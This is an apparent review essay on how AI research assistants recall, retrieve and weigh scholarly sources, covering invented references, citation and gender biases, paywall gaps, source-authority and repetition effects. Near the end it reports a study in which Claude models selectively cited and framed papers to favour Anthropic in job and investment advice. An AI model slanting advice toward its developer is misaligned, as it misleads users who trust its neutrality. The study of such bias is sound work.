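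Naser also observes that the models that invented the fewest papers were the most likely to recommend open-access and highly cited work. For citations, this pattern depends heavily on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer and named many of the same papers. Ranking the ten models by strict accuracy and by median citations gives a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Without the two GPT-5 models, the correlation falls to about zero, or 0.3 on the looser count. The link with open access holds up better, falling from about 0.8 to 0.5 on the strict count when those two models are removed.

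### Why accuracy and variety can pull apart

Even if the audit is weak evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and variety, the way models remember references gives a good reason to expect one. For Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 named five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Niimi checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely right, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, the model's version came closer to the true reference as the paper's citations increased:

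similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

A similarity of 1 means a near-perfect copy. The formula gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Similarity rises with citations, probably because the details of a famous paper are repeated in thousands of reference lists, blog posts and course pages.

Niimi also proposes a threshold of about 1,250 citations, above which GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word, but the cutoff is not that sharp. The number comes from the least cited paper in the near-perfect group, and one paper with 12,218 citations reached a similarity of only 0.82.

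A model can make fewer mistakes by recommending only famous papers. Suppose a topic has 10 famous papers and 10 obscure ones, and a model can recall 9 of the famous ones and 3 of the obscure ones. If it tries to list all 20, it gives 12 real references and 8 false ones, and a quarter of the real ones are obscure. If it lists only the famous papers, its error rate drops from 40% to 10%, but the user sees no obscure work.

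The two GPT-5 models each gave about 3,300 to 3,600 references in the audit, while the other models gave between 6,800 and 9,000. Naser suggests that the developer may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident.

Checks for invented references could have the same side effect. In the audit, only 16.5% of titles named by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of titles named by at least three. Keeping only the second group is an easy and effective filter. But models are most likely to name the same paper when they have all learned it well, so the filter would probably also discard real but little-known papers.

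New work is at a disadvantage too. All ten models invented a larger share of their references when asked for recent advances (74.1% overall) than when asked for influential papers (55.0%). Both rates are higher than the 42% for all 69,557 references, possibly because the total includes a third kind of prompt, in which models chose from a supplied list of papers. If so, the audit's open-access and citation figures partly reflect what was on those lists.

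### Gender, country and personal ties

An assistant with search usually picks from a list of papers that the search returned. The information scientist Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether authors' names affect this choice. Four models each received a paper's title and abstract with 20 to 48 of its real references, and had to select the ten most relevant. The experiment replaced the real authors with invented male or female names and rotated these, so that each reference appeared under both. The measure was

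selection ratio = share of selected papers / share of available papers

If 15 of 20 candidates have male names and the model selects ten candidates, nine of them with male names, the ratio of selected share to candidate share is 90% / 75% = 1.2 for men and 10% / 25% = 0.4 for women. A model that ignored names would average about 1 for both.

GPT-4o favoured male names whenever the list was unbalanced. The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, had no consistent preference for either gender. But when men were the majority on a list of 30 or more, every model except GPT-4o-mini selected more men than their share of the list. When women were the majority, they got at most a slight advantage. On evenly split lists, no model showed a significant bias.

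Instructions in the prompt reduced the bias only modestly. Hiding authors' names from the model while it selects papers might be a simpler remedy. This would matter most in fields where men write most of the papers, because searches there tend to return lists of papers mostly by men, and the models did worst on such lists.

Other research found little sign that models worsen existing inequalities. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. It compared their answers with lists compiled from citation counts and expert judgement, and found no significant difference in gender, race or country. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the lists did, but this could be chance. The models matched the lists almost exactly on gender, so they reproduced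 the field's male majority.

In the same study, Tian and colleagues asked models for important papers and rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited ones, although the abstract states that they do. The test could hardly have detected such a bias, because they had also used citation counts to compile the comparison list. They also discarded any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations.

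There is better evidence that models partly correct another human habit, citing oneself and one's friends. In the larger study by Algaba and colleagues, the real papers GPT-4o suggested included fewer of the citing authors' own than the human lists did. Liu and colleagues had models rewrite sentences containing citations, and measured personal ties with a network of 20 million links between co-authors. Human authors often cited people close to them in this network, especially to support a claim, while the models chose more distant authors. This could be an advantage in a small field like alignment, where many researchers know one another.

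The tendency to favour famous researchers also varies by field and region. Kalhor (2025) examined co-author networks generated by language models and found a general bias towards highly cited researchers, but more balanced results in clinical medicine and in parts of Africa.

Invented references can also add to inequality, because they often name real people as authors. *Hallucinated Citations and the Matthew Effect*, a post on the blog Daughter Number Three (2026), reports a study's finding that false references disproportionately credit men who already have many citations. In that study, 85% of the false references in preprints remained in the journal versions.

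### Fame as a sign of quality

Jefferson Pooley, a media scholar, argues in LSE Impact's *The Matthew effect in AI summary* that AI research tools will carry the Matthew effect into new academic hierarchies. According to Feedbagel's *AI research tools risk entrenching academic biases through the Matthew effect*, a digest of the post, these tools summarise and rank more literature than anyone can read. The literature they learn from already reflects unequal attention, and Pooley expects the tools to reproduce that inequality in ways that become increasingly hard to audit.

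The summary format makes this worse. Google Scholar shows each result's citation count, but a paragraph that cites four papers doesn't show whether the tool chose them for their evidence or their fame.

One argument for recommending famous papers is that fame is evidence of quality. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), an earlier version of the study of scholars' gender and country, states that citations directly reflect the impact and quality of research. It doesn't test this assumption, but the assumption is reasonable up to a point. If thousands of researchers have used a paper, some of them would probably have noticed a serious flaw, and a newcomer to the field should probably know the paper anyway. Greenberg's case of the muscle disease shows how badly citation counts can mislead when most researchers cite a paper without checking its data.

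This reply justifies giving citations some weight, but not more weight than experts give them. Algaba and colleagues found in both studies that models do give them more. The human authors knew their subjects and still chose less famous papers. Some of those choices were surely favours to colleagues, so the human lists are an imperfect standard. But others were made because a less famous paper suited the purpose better. Liu and colleagues found that models favoured popular papers most in sentences that contrast one work with another, where human authors more often cite recent, niche research. An assistant with this habit could describe the standard view well but miss the new paper that disputes it.

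The models' suggestions were at least on topic. In the larger study, Algaba and colleagues compared each reference's title with the citing paper's title and abstract, and GPT-4o's references were about as close in meaning to the citing paper as the human ones. However, its invented references scored slightly higher than its real ones, so the test shows only that a title sounds right. A more direct test would have experts rate both lists without knowing which came from a model.

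### What search may change

Most of these tests made models work from memory, which is no longer how people usually use an AI research assistant. Algaba and colleagues deliberately left out search, partly because they expected search-based tools to spread research much as existing search engines do. The tested models are also now old or small. Naser excluded the largest ones available at the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus.

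Search should greatly reduce the number of invented references. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* links the many false references in early ChatGPT answers to its lack of web search. Search also makes accuracy depend less on a paper's fame, because a model can copy the details of a paper with three citations as easily as those of a paper with 3,000. Naming only famous papers is then a much less useful precaution against errors.

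Famous papers would keep some advantages, because the model may still search for them by name and a citation-ranked search engine would favour them. The model then has to choose among the results, and the experiment with male and female names shows that irrelevant details can influence that choice even when every candidate is a real reference. But Kusumegi and colleagues found more varied reading among Bing users, which suggests that AI search can broaden what people see. Which effect is larger probably depends on the search engine as much as on the model.

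For alignment questions, the tests would also need to include forum posts in the database and count links between posts as well as citations. Semantic Scholar, SciSciNet and similar indexes cover academic publications, so a researcher using them would probably count a correctly recalled Alignment Forum post as made up. Citation counts are also a poor measure of how well known a post is. A post with few formal citations may come up in hundreds of comment threads, and a model trained on those threads could recall it better than a well-cited paper.

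## What AI assistants miss behind paywalls and blocked sites

An assistant with search can use a paper it doesn't remember, but only if it can get the text. Many journals charge for access, some websites block automated visitors, and some older articles are online only as scanned images. An answer based on half of the relevant papers can look as complete as one based on all of them.

### A search with a known answer

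Counting what a search missed requires a list of what it should have found. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses a list from an earlier review, led by Schultz, of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review team searched Google Scholar, the subscription index Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Four are specifically about the plume, 14 make it an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it only in passing.

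In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools, without showing them the review, to find as many articles containing the phrase as they could. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its browser.

| Tool | Articles found | Coverage of the 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 39% |
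| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 15% |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | 57 | 56% |

Gemini's true figure may be higher, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. Each tool also missed important articles, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discuss the plume in substance.

Without the list, judging the searches by their overlap would have led to a large overestimate of their coverage. Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research must have shared at least 25 articles, since all five tools together found only 57. If the two searches were independent, the share of ChatGPT's articles that Codex also found would be a fair estimate of Codex's coverage of the whole literature. That share is at least 25 out of 40, or 63%, which implies a literature of at most 67 articles. The real number is 102. The two tools run on the same model and probably met many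 of the same obstacles, so they tended to miss the same articles.

The list itself leaves out articles that use another name for the plume, and any that the review team failed to find.

### What a library login changed

The five tools had not all run under the same conditions, so Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran a paired test. Codex and Claude Code each did the same search twice, first without a login and then with Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79.

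| Share of articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 41% | 80% | 15% | 77% |
| From the publisher Wiley (62 articles) | 34% | 85% | 19% | 85% |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code without the login, but the two found almost equal numbers with it. Most of the original difference therefore seems to come from what each agent could reach, not from how well its model searched. A user who compared the two agents on the open web could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Codex's model was much better at searching.

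Each agent ran only once under each condition, so small differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 15 to 79 almost certainly isn't. Signing in gave the agents access to subscription content and got them past websites that had blocked them, but the test can't separate these two effects.

### Four barriers

Subscriptions are the most obvious barrier. Without the university's login, neither agent could use Web of Science, and much of the text in subscription journals was closed to them.

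The second barrier, which remains even for subscribers, is that Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it can't find an article that uses a term only in its main text. A search there for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. This kind of index works well for finding papers about a subject but badly for finding a useful paragraph in a paper about something else, and one discipline's work often becomes relevant to another through such paragraphs.

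Some articles are online only as images. Wiley provides articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 as scanned pages, with basic details and a reference list. A person with access can read the scan, but a text search finds nothing in it. Together, the five tools found only 2 of the 11 older *Weather* articles, compared with 7 of 11 from other journals in the same period.

Finally, some sites block automated visits, even to pages that are free to read. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free to everyone after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list, while Codex, which the site allowed, found 8. A tool's results can therefore depend on which company's software visits the site. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents.

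These barriers affect older work most. The five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. None of the tools named a 1998 article in *Weather*, one of the four specifically about the plume. Algaba and colleagues found the opposite tendency when GPT-4 suggested machine-learning papers from memory.

Logging in almost eliminated Codex's gap in coverage between old and new articles. It raised Claude Code's coverage of both but widened the gap from 27 percentage points to 54.

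### Reading all 102 articles

To test the tools when access was no longer a problem, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article, including whether the article discussed the plume in substance or only mentioned it.

All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles. But Codex also labelled 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Codex labelled 84 articles as substantial discussions of the plume, more than four times the true number. Someone who relied on its labels would think researchers had studied the plume far more thoroughly than they had. Checking the quotations in Codex's and Claude Code's tables would not have revealed the problem, because they were all accurate.

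The tools then wrote syntheses of the literature on ten themes. Schultz and Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review, scored them without knowing which tool had written which. On a scale from 1 to 5, both reviewers gave every tool a higher average for truthfulness than for insight. Anderson-Frey, who commented "just a summary without any insights", gave averages of 3.6 to 3.8 for truthfulness and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Schultz gave higher scores, especially to Claude Code, which averaged 4.3 for truthfulness and 4.2 for insight. The reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so their scores are a poor guide to which tool is best.

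The instructions probably explain some of the dullness. They included detailed penalties for unsupported statements but no request for interpretation, so a cautious summary was the safest response. They don't explain the overconfidence, because they prohibited claiming a consensus that the articles didn't demonstrate. All three tools still overstated how far researchers agreed, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, although the original 1968 definition is of warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert noticed the error, but a newcomer given a correct citation to one of those articles probably wouldn't have.

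### Papers within reach that a search still misses

Paywalls and blocked sites do not explain every omission. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the literature assistant Elicit against four recent health reviews, on fertility drugs, breast reconstruction, the harms of vaping and the cost-effectiveness of exercise programmes. Trained searchers had used several databases for each review.

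In early 2025, Lau and Golder put each review's question to Elicit. It picked the 500 most relevant papers from an index of over 126 million, judging by titles and abstracts, and then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the review's own. They calculated sensitivity, another name for coverage:

sensitivity = eligible papers the search found / all known eligible papers

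The original vaping review included 56 papers. Elicit kept 14 of these and found two more that qualified, so its sensitivity was 16/58, or 28%. Average sensitivity across the four reviews was 39.5% for Elicit and 94.5% for the traditional searches.

The second figure makes the traditional searches look better than they were, because those searches had found most of the known papers. Papers that both methods missed don't lower either figure. Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original reviewers had missed, including four fertility trials that were in neither of the two main medical databases. But this bias can't account for a difference of 55 points.

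Before screening, about 6% of the 2,000 papers that Elicit retrieved met the criteria, compared with 7.55% for the traditional searches. Elicit looked more precise because its figure of 41.8% covered only the papers it kept after screening.

Lau and Golder's counts also show where the missing papers went. The original reviews included 195 papers, and Elicit's final selections left out 125 of them:

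| What happened to the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Elicit retrieved it but screened it out | 34 |
| It was in the index, but not among the 500 that Elicit retrieved | 76 |
| It was not in the index | 15 |

Of the 76 papers in the middle row, 51 were free to read, so Lau and Golder think the main problem was Elicit's search, not its access to journals. Yet in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of their own research agent and cite the 39.5% as the sensitivity of tools restricted to open-access papers. Greenberg found the same kind of citation distortion in the muscle-disease literature. But Weidener and colleagues' agent really can't read subscription articles, and they estimate that it may miss about half of the relevant literature in some fields.

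The plume test and the Elicit test probably point to different causes because their tasks differ. Most of the plume articles mention the phrase only in passing, so finding them usually requires searching the full text. A paper on the harms of vaping normally states its subject in the abstract, which is free to read even if the full text is paywalled.

Elicit has since improved. In November 2026, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues reported in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* that its search found an average of 95.0% of the included studies across 888 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews. The comparable figure from the earlier test is about 54%, the average share of each original review's papers that appeared in Elicit's first 500 results, before screening. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of test. Tang and colleagues, who work for Elicit and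 the drug company Pfizer, counted only studies with a working digital identifier, which probably excluded some of the hardest to find. They also don't state how many results each search returned, and a longer list of results would include more of the studies.

Other tools may be much worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 evaluations of 22 AI search tools, in which coverage ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%. Adam last searched for evaluations in October 2025, so the newest tools are missing. But the range is wide enough that a good result for one assistant is little reason to trust another.

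### Why alignment may look self-contained

Nobody appears to have run either kind of test on alignment questions, so the following is inferred from these other fields. Most alignment writing is free to read, but much of the relevant philosophy, psychology, law and economics is not. An assistant that can read only the open web may therefore treat alignment as more self-contained than it is.

*Snapshot 2024* (2025) puts the open-access share of 2024 social science publications at 41%. As a rough illustration, suppose 50 alignment documents and 50 social science papers are relevant to a question, and an assistant can open 90% of the first group and 41% of the second. It reads 45 alignment documents and about 20 social science papers, so alignment's share of its reading rises from 50% to 69%, even though the assistant has shown no preference for alignment writers.

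Alignment is the exception by this measure, not the social sciences, since the share for the physical sciences was only 38%. Figures from STM, an association of academic publishers, differ slightly. Its *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* shows a larger subscription-only share in the social sciences and humanities than in science and medicine for 2022. But STM also reports that this share fell faster in the social sciences and humanities over the ten years to 2025, by 29% compared with 15%. The skew may therefore shrink for new papers, though much of the older work will probably stay closed.

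UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching* summarises a 2025 study in which Friesen and Roy put 30 professional questions to five chatbots. The chatbots rarely retrieved paywalled sources or court decisions, and were more likely to cite blogs and professional websites on legal questions. If asked who is liable for harm done by an AI agent, an assistant might therefore rely on commentary by people in the AI field and miss the cases that lawyers would start from.

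Missing sources can also make old ideas look new. Economists have studied for decades how to reward workers whose effort an employer can only partly observe, a problem that closely resembles training an AI system with an imperfect measure of success. An assistant that can't open this work may credit the idea to the first forum post that described it, or recommend a project as new when economists have already tried it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that produced results in optimisation, thermodynamics and other fields. Literature that the agents couldn't reach "contributed nothing" to their work, and the researchers acknowledge that they can claim novelty only relative to what they and the agents could reach.

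Several things could weaken the effect in alignment. Abstracts are usually open, and one can be enough to alert an assistant to a neighbouring field. Many academics also post free drafts. A model already knows something about well-known philosophy and economics from its training, although Naser found that models without search also favour open-access papers. Blocked sites could even have the opposite effect. If a forum blocked an assistant's requests, the assistant would lose much of alignment's theory, even if it was free to read.

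Library access would help, but many people who use AI assistants for alignment research don't have it. As a simpler precaution, the assistant could list the relevant papers it found but couldn't open, with their abstracts and what blocked access. The user could then look for other copies, and might sometimes be able to tell how much the unread papers could change the answer.

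## How models weigh sources that disagree or repeat each other

An AI research assistant has to decide which of the documents it reads to believe. For example, one preprint may report that a training method makes models less deceptive, another may report that it doesn't, and six forum posts may repeat the first result. The assistant's answer can depend on source preference, which is a model's tendency to favour a claim because of who published it rather than what it says, and on the repetition effect, which is a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, even when the repetition adds no evidence.

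Earlier research looked at the text rather than the publisher. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to answer from these alone, and counted how often its answer matched each passage. Relevance to the question mattered most. The model's answer matched a passage much more often if the passage began with a line stating that it was about the question, while adding scientific references made little difference or made a match less likely.

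An assistant with this habit might rely more on a forum post titled with the user's question than on a paper with better evidence and a vaguer title. But Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 without giving them the sources' web addresses or publication dates, so their results show little about how models treat different publishers.

### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of the source by using facts that no model could have learned in training. They took tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, producing 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other and were about equally plausible. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media accounts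 with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

Each of 13 open models (models that anyone can download and run) had to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with a source named for each table. The measure was

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. Suppose a model gives A 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any leaning towards version A itself. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

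All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then named people and social media users, who were close together. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but academic titles helped only slightly.

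Some of this is reasonable, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's date of birth right. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that their order is correct, and they point out that outside interests can capture institutions. The order also doesn't account for expertise. On a technical question about AI, a researcher who ran the experiment is a better source than a newspaper that reported it.

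When the tables named no sources, nothing in them showed which version was right, so the best answer was that the question couldn't be answered. Schuster and colleagues added this option in a further test, but seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Only Qwen2.5 32B without sources (59.4%) and Qwen2.5 14B with sources (55.9%) went above 50%. An assistant built on one of the other models might confidently pick a side when it should report that its sources conflict.

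Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to learn its preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked each of the 13 models about 15 pairs of source types, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model stated a stronger preference than it had shown when choosing between facts, and in 38 it stated the opposite preference.

### The same paper under different labels

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with research papers and real publication venues. The researchers took several recent preprints and had ChatGPT reword each one's title and abstract in two ways, so both versions described the same research. They then labelled the two versions with different venues, drawn from 50 leading journals, conferences and workshops, and asked 12 models which paper was more suitable for a university seminar.

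The models' preferences depended on the subject. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the subject was medicine but only 19% when it was computer vision. This is better than always choosing the most famous name, since a medical journal's reviewers know little about computer vision. But the models were still using the label to choose between two descriptions of the same work. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones.

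In a separate test using news stories about 3,855 events, Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet. The models chose much as before, and some favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even more. Khan and colleagues did not try this instruction on research papers.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 250 computer-science questions, each with ten real papers to choose from. Every paper came with its venue, citation count, and authors' institutions and h-indices (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The team then swapped these details between high-status and low-status papers without changing the titles or abstracts, and 39.2% of the recommendations changed.

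That figure probably overstates the effect of status. The models ran at their default settings, so the same prompt could produce different answers, and only 40.9% of the changes were to a paper with higher-status details. The drop in recommendations for papers that actually had high status is better evidence. These papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their own details, but only 32.5% after the swap. Random variation alone is very unlikely to cause such a large drop.

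The newest models were less affected. GPT-5.4 changed 22.4% of its recommendations, compared with 63.2% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When Jinadu and colleagues instead gave middling papers inflated details, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose those papers slightly less often than chance.

In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence of all these details, and the authors' institutions had almost none. This seems to conflict with *Justice in Judgment* (2025), which reports that models acting as peer reviewers strongly favour authors from highly ranked institutions. The results may differ because the tasks do, since a paper under review doesn't have a venue yet and the institution is one of the few signs of status available.

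Alignment of language models had the second-lowest rate of changed recommendations among the 25 topics, at 27.3%. Venue could still matter more in alignment than in most fields, because so much of the work is on arXiv, which Jinadu and colleagues put in the lowest tier of their venue scale. If a newer preprint corrects a conference paper, a model that prefers higher-tier venues may still rely on the conference paper.

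A strict instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction to disregard fame and citation counts reduced it only to 41.9%, and slightly increased it for the three large commercial models. The strict instruction reduced the share of explanations that mentioned signs of status much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user who read only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved.

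Neither Schuster and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested alignment forums as sources. A model might treat an Alignment Forum post as social media, as the work of a named person or as a specialist publication, and could weigh it quite differently in each case. It could also give less weight to a well-known alignment researcher who posts under a username. In Khan and colleagues' news tests, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its handle on the social network X.

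If models do rank forum posts with social media, this would mainly affect alignment theory, because most of it appears in forum posts. Preferring reviewed work is sensible when a user can't check the evidence, but less so when a post contains a complete proof and the conference paper that disagrees with it makes only a passing remark.

### Repetition without new evidence

Source preferences were easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media accounts, the most and least favoured sources overall, and added support for the social media claim in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preference for each way, compared with a single social media table.

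| Support for the social media claim | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different accounts | 33.90 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.04 |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.17 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they stayed with the government, although two accounts supported the claim there too. Comparing the rows suggests that a second account added only about 4 to 6 points, while a second copy of the table added about 28 to 30. The models were therefore responding mostly to reading the same text twice, rather than to a majority of sources.

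Even in the first row, the majority is only two accounts that agree. When two accounts post identical tables, one may well have copied the other, and a careful reader would want to know whether one did before counting them separately.

The models usually favored a repeated table with no source over a single table that had one. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source does offer some protection against it. Psychologists have similarly found that people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it just once more, which is called the illusory truth effect.

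Instructions helped only partly here too. When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition alone influence them, the repetition effect shrank, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of sources.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and kept one of them, the teacher, unchanged. They trained the other, the student, to match the answers that the teacher gave when nothing was repeated. The student had to do this both on ordinary pairs and on pairs in which one table appeared twice:

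loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repeats) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repeats)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's source preferences, and the second penalises the model for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

The student model was trained on newspapers and named people, then tested on government agencies and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues also added an instruction to consider credibility. With both the training and the instruction, the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government source fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. Against social media accounts, it fell by 78.3%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

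This result is promising, but it covers one small model and simple tables. Since the training only repeated tables, it's unclear whether the student would still give enough weight to a second experiment that really did confirm the first. Treating every replication as a repeat would also be a problem, and a serious one in alignment, where there is little independent verification.

All of these figures also come from models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. An assistant that reasons first might notice that two passages are identical. But repeats in a real search are harder to spot than identical tables because people usually use their own words, and Schuster and colleagues did not test reworded repeats.

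### What five forum posts are worth

The cost of miscounting is easiest to see with odds. Each new document multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a factor:

factor = P(document appears, if the claim is true) / P(document appears, if the claim is false)

Both probabilities must account for the documents already read. A first report of an experiment might double the odds, because such a report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Once the report is out, a post summarising it is probably just as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so its factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

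Suppose the odds start even and an assistant finds five forum posts in favour of a claim, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the assistant counts them as independent, its confidence rises to 97%, as with the five documents on sycophancy. But if all five restate one argument, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Many real cases are in between. Some people check a paper's calculations before they recommend it, and their approval is weak evidence that it has no obvious mistake. If the odds start even, the first post doubles them, and each of the other four multiplies them by 1.2, the odds become about 4.1 to 1, or 81%. Such checks matter for conceptual arguments, which have no experiment to repeat. When several able people have looked for a flaw in an argument and found none, that is a reason to trust it more, even though they all read the same text.

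Miscounting does more damage when there is contrary evidence. Suppose the assistant also finds a failed replication that halves the odds:

| How the assistant counts the five posts | Confidence before the failed replication | Confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| As five independent pieces of evidence | 97% | 94% |
| As one report and four partial checks | 81% | 67% |
| As one argument, restated | 67% | 50% |

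An assistant that counts every post separately would give the failed replication little weight, while one that recognises the restatements would tell the user that the question is open.

This mistake is easy to make in alignment research. A laboratory might publish a paper on its website, announce it on the Alignment Forum and cross-post the announcement to LessWrong. A newsletter might then summarise the paper, and someone else might write a post about what it means for their own research. A search could return all five documents, with different authors and on different sites, even though they all stem from one experiment. They would look more independent than the four supportive papers on beta amyloid, which openly came from one laboratory.

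Removing exact duplicates would catch the cross-post but not the summary or the commentary. A better method is to trace each document to the study or argument it relies on, and count the distinct studies and arguments. Links and references help, as do matching details such as the same sample size. The assistant could then report, for example, that five posts support the claim but all rely on one experiment. It should still read the restatements, because a commentary may contain an objection that the paper doesn't mention.

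Models probably don't make such adjustments to their confidence without help. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured how confident two older models said they were after reading different kinds of evidence. When GPT-3.5 received misleading explanations with school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, but its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%. GPT-4o did better, lowering its confidence from 92% to 88% as its accuracy fell from 24% to about 17%, but it was still far too confident. Both models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source, even where this did not make their answers more accurate. The study did not test repeated evidence.

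### Models and the companies that build them

An alignment assistant often has to judge research by the company that built its model. AI companies write a small share of safety papers, but their papers are among the most cited, and some are about the model the assistant runs on. Nobody appears to have tested whether models favour their own developer's research. Several recent studies have tested closely related questions, and their results suggest that the answer could differ between companies.

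*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest test. A user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but less interesting job at another. Friends claim that research shows interesting work matters most, and the user asks only for the names of relevant papers, with short summaries. The companies' names should not affect the list.

Anthropic's models favoured their own company in how they used sources to advise people on job offers. One relevant paper, from 2001, argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept an offer. Claude Fable 5 included it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also somewhat more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. OpenAI's models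 had no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against its own company.

Checking the citations would not reveal this, because the paper exists and is relevant. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer. The other models almost never did. Betley and colleagues caution against using their tests to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

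In another of their tests, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Value Leakage* objected that Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, although it has no stake in the company. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a view of Anthropic that models share. The job test should also be run on other companies' models, to see which papers they recommend when Anthropic makes the offer.

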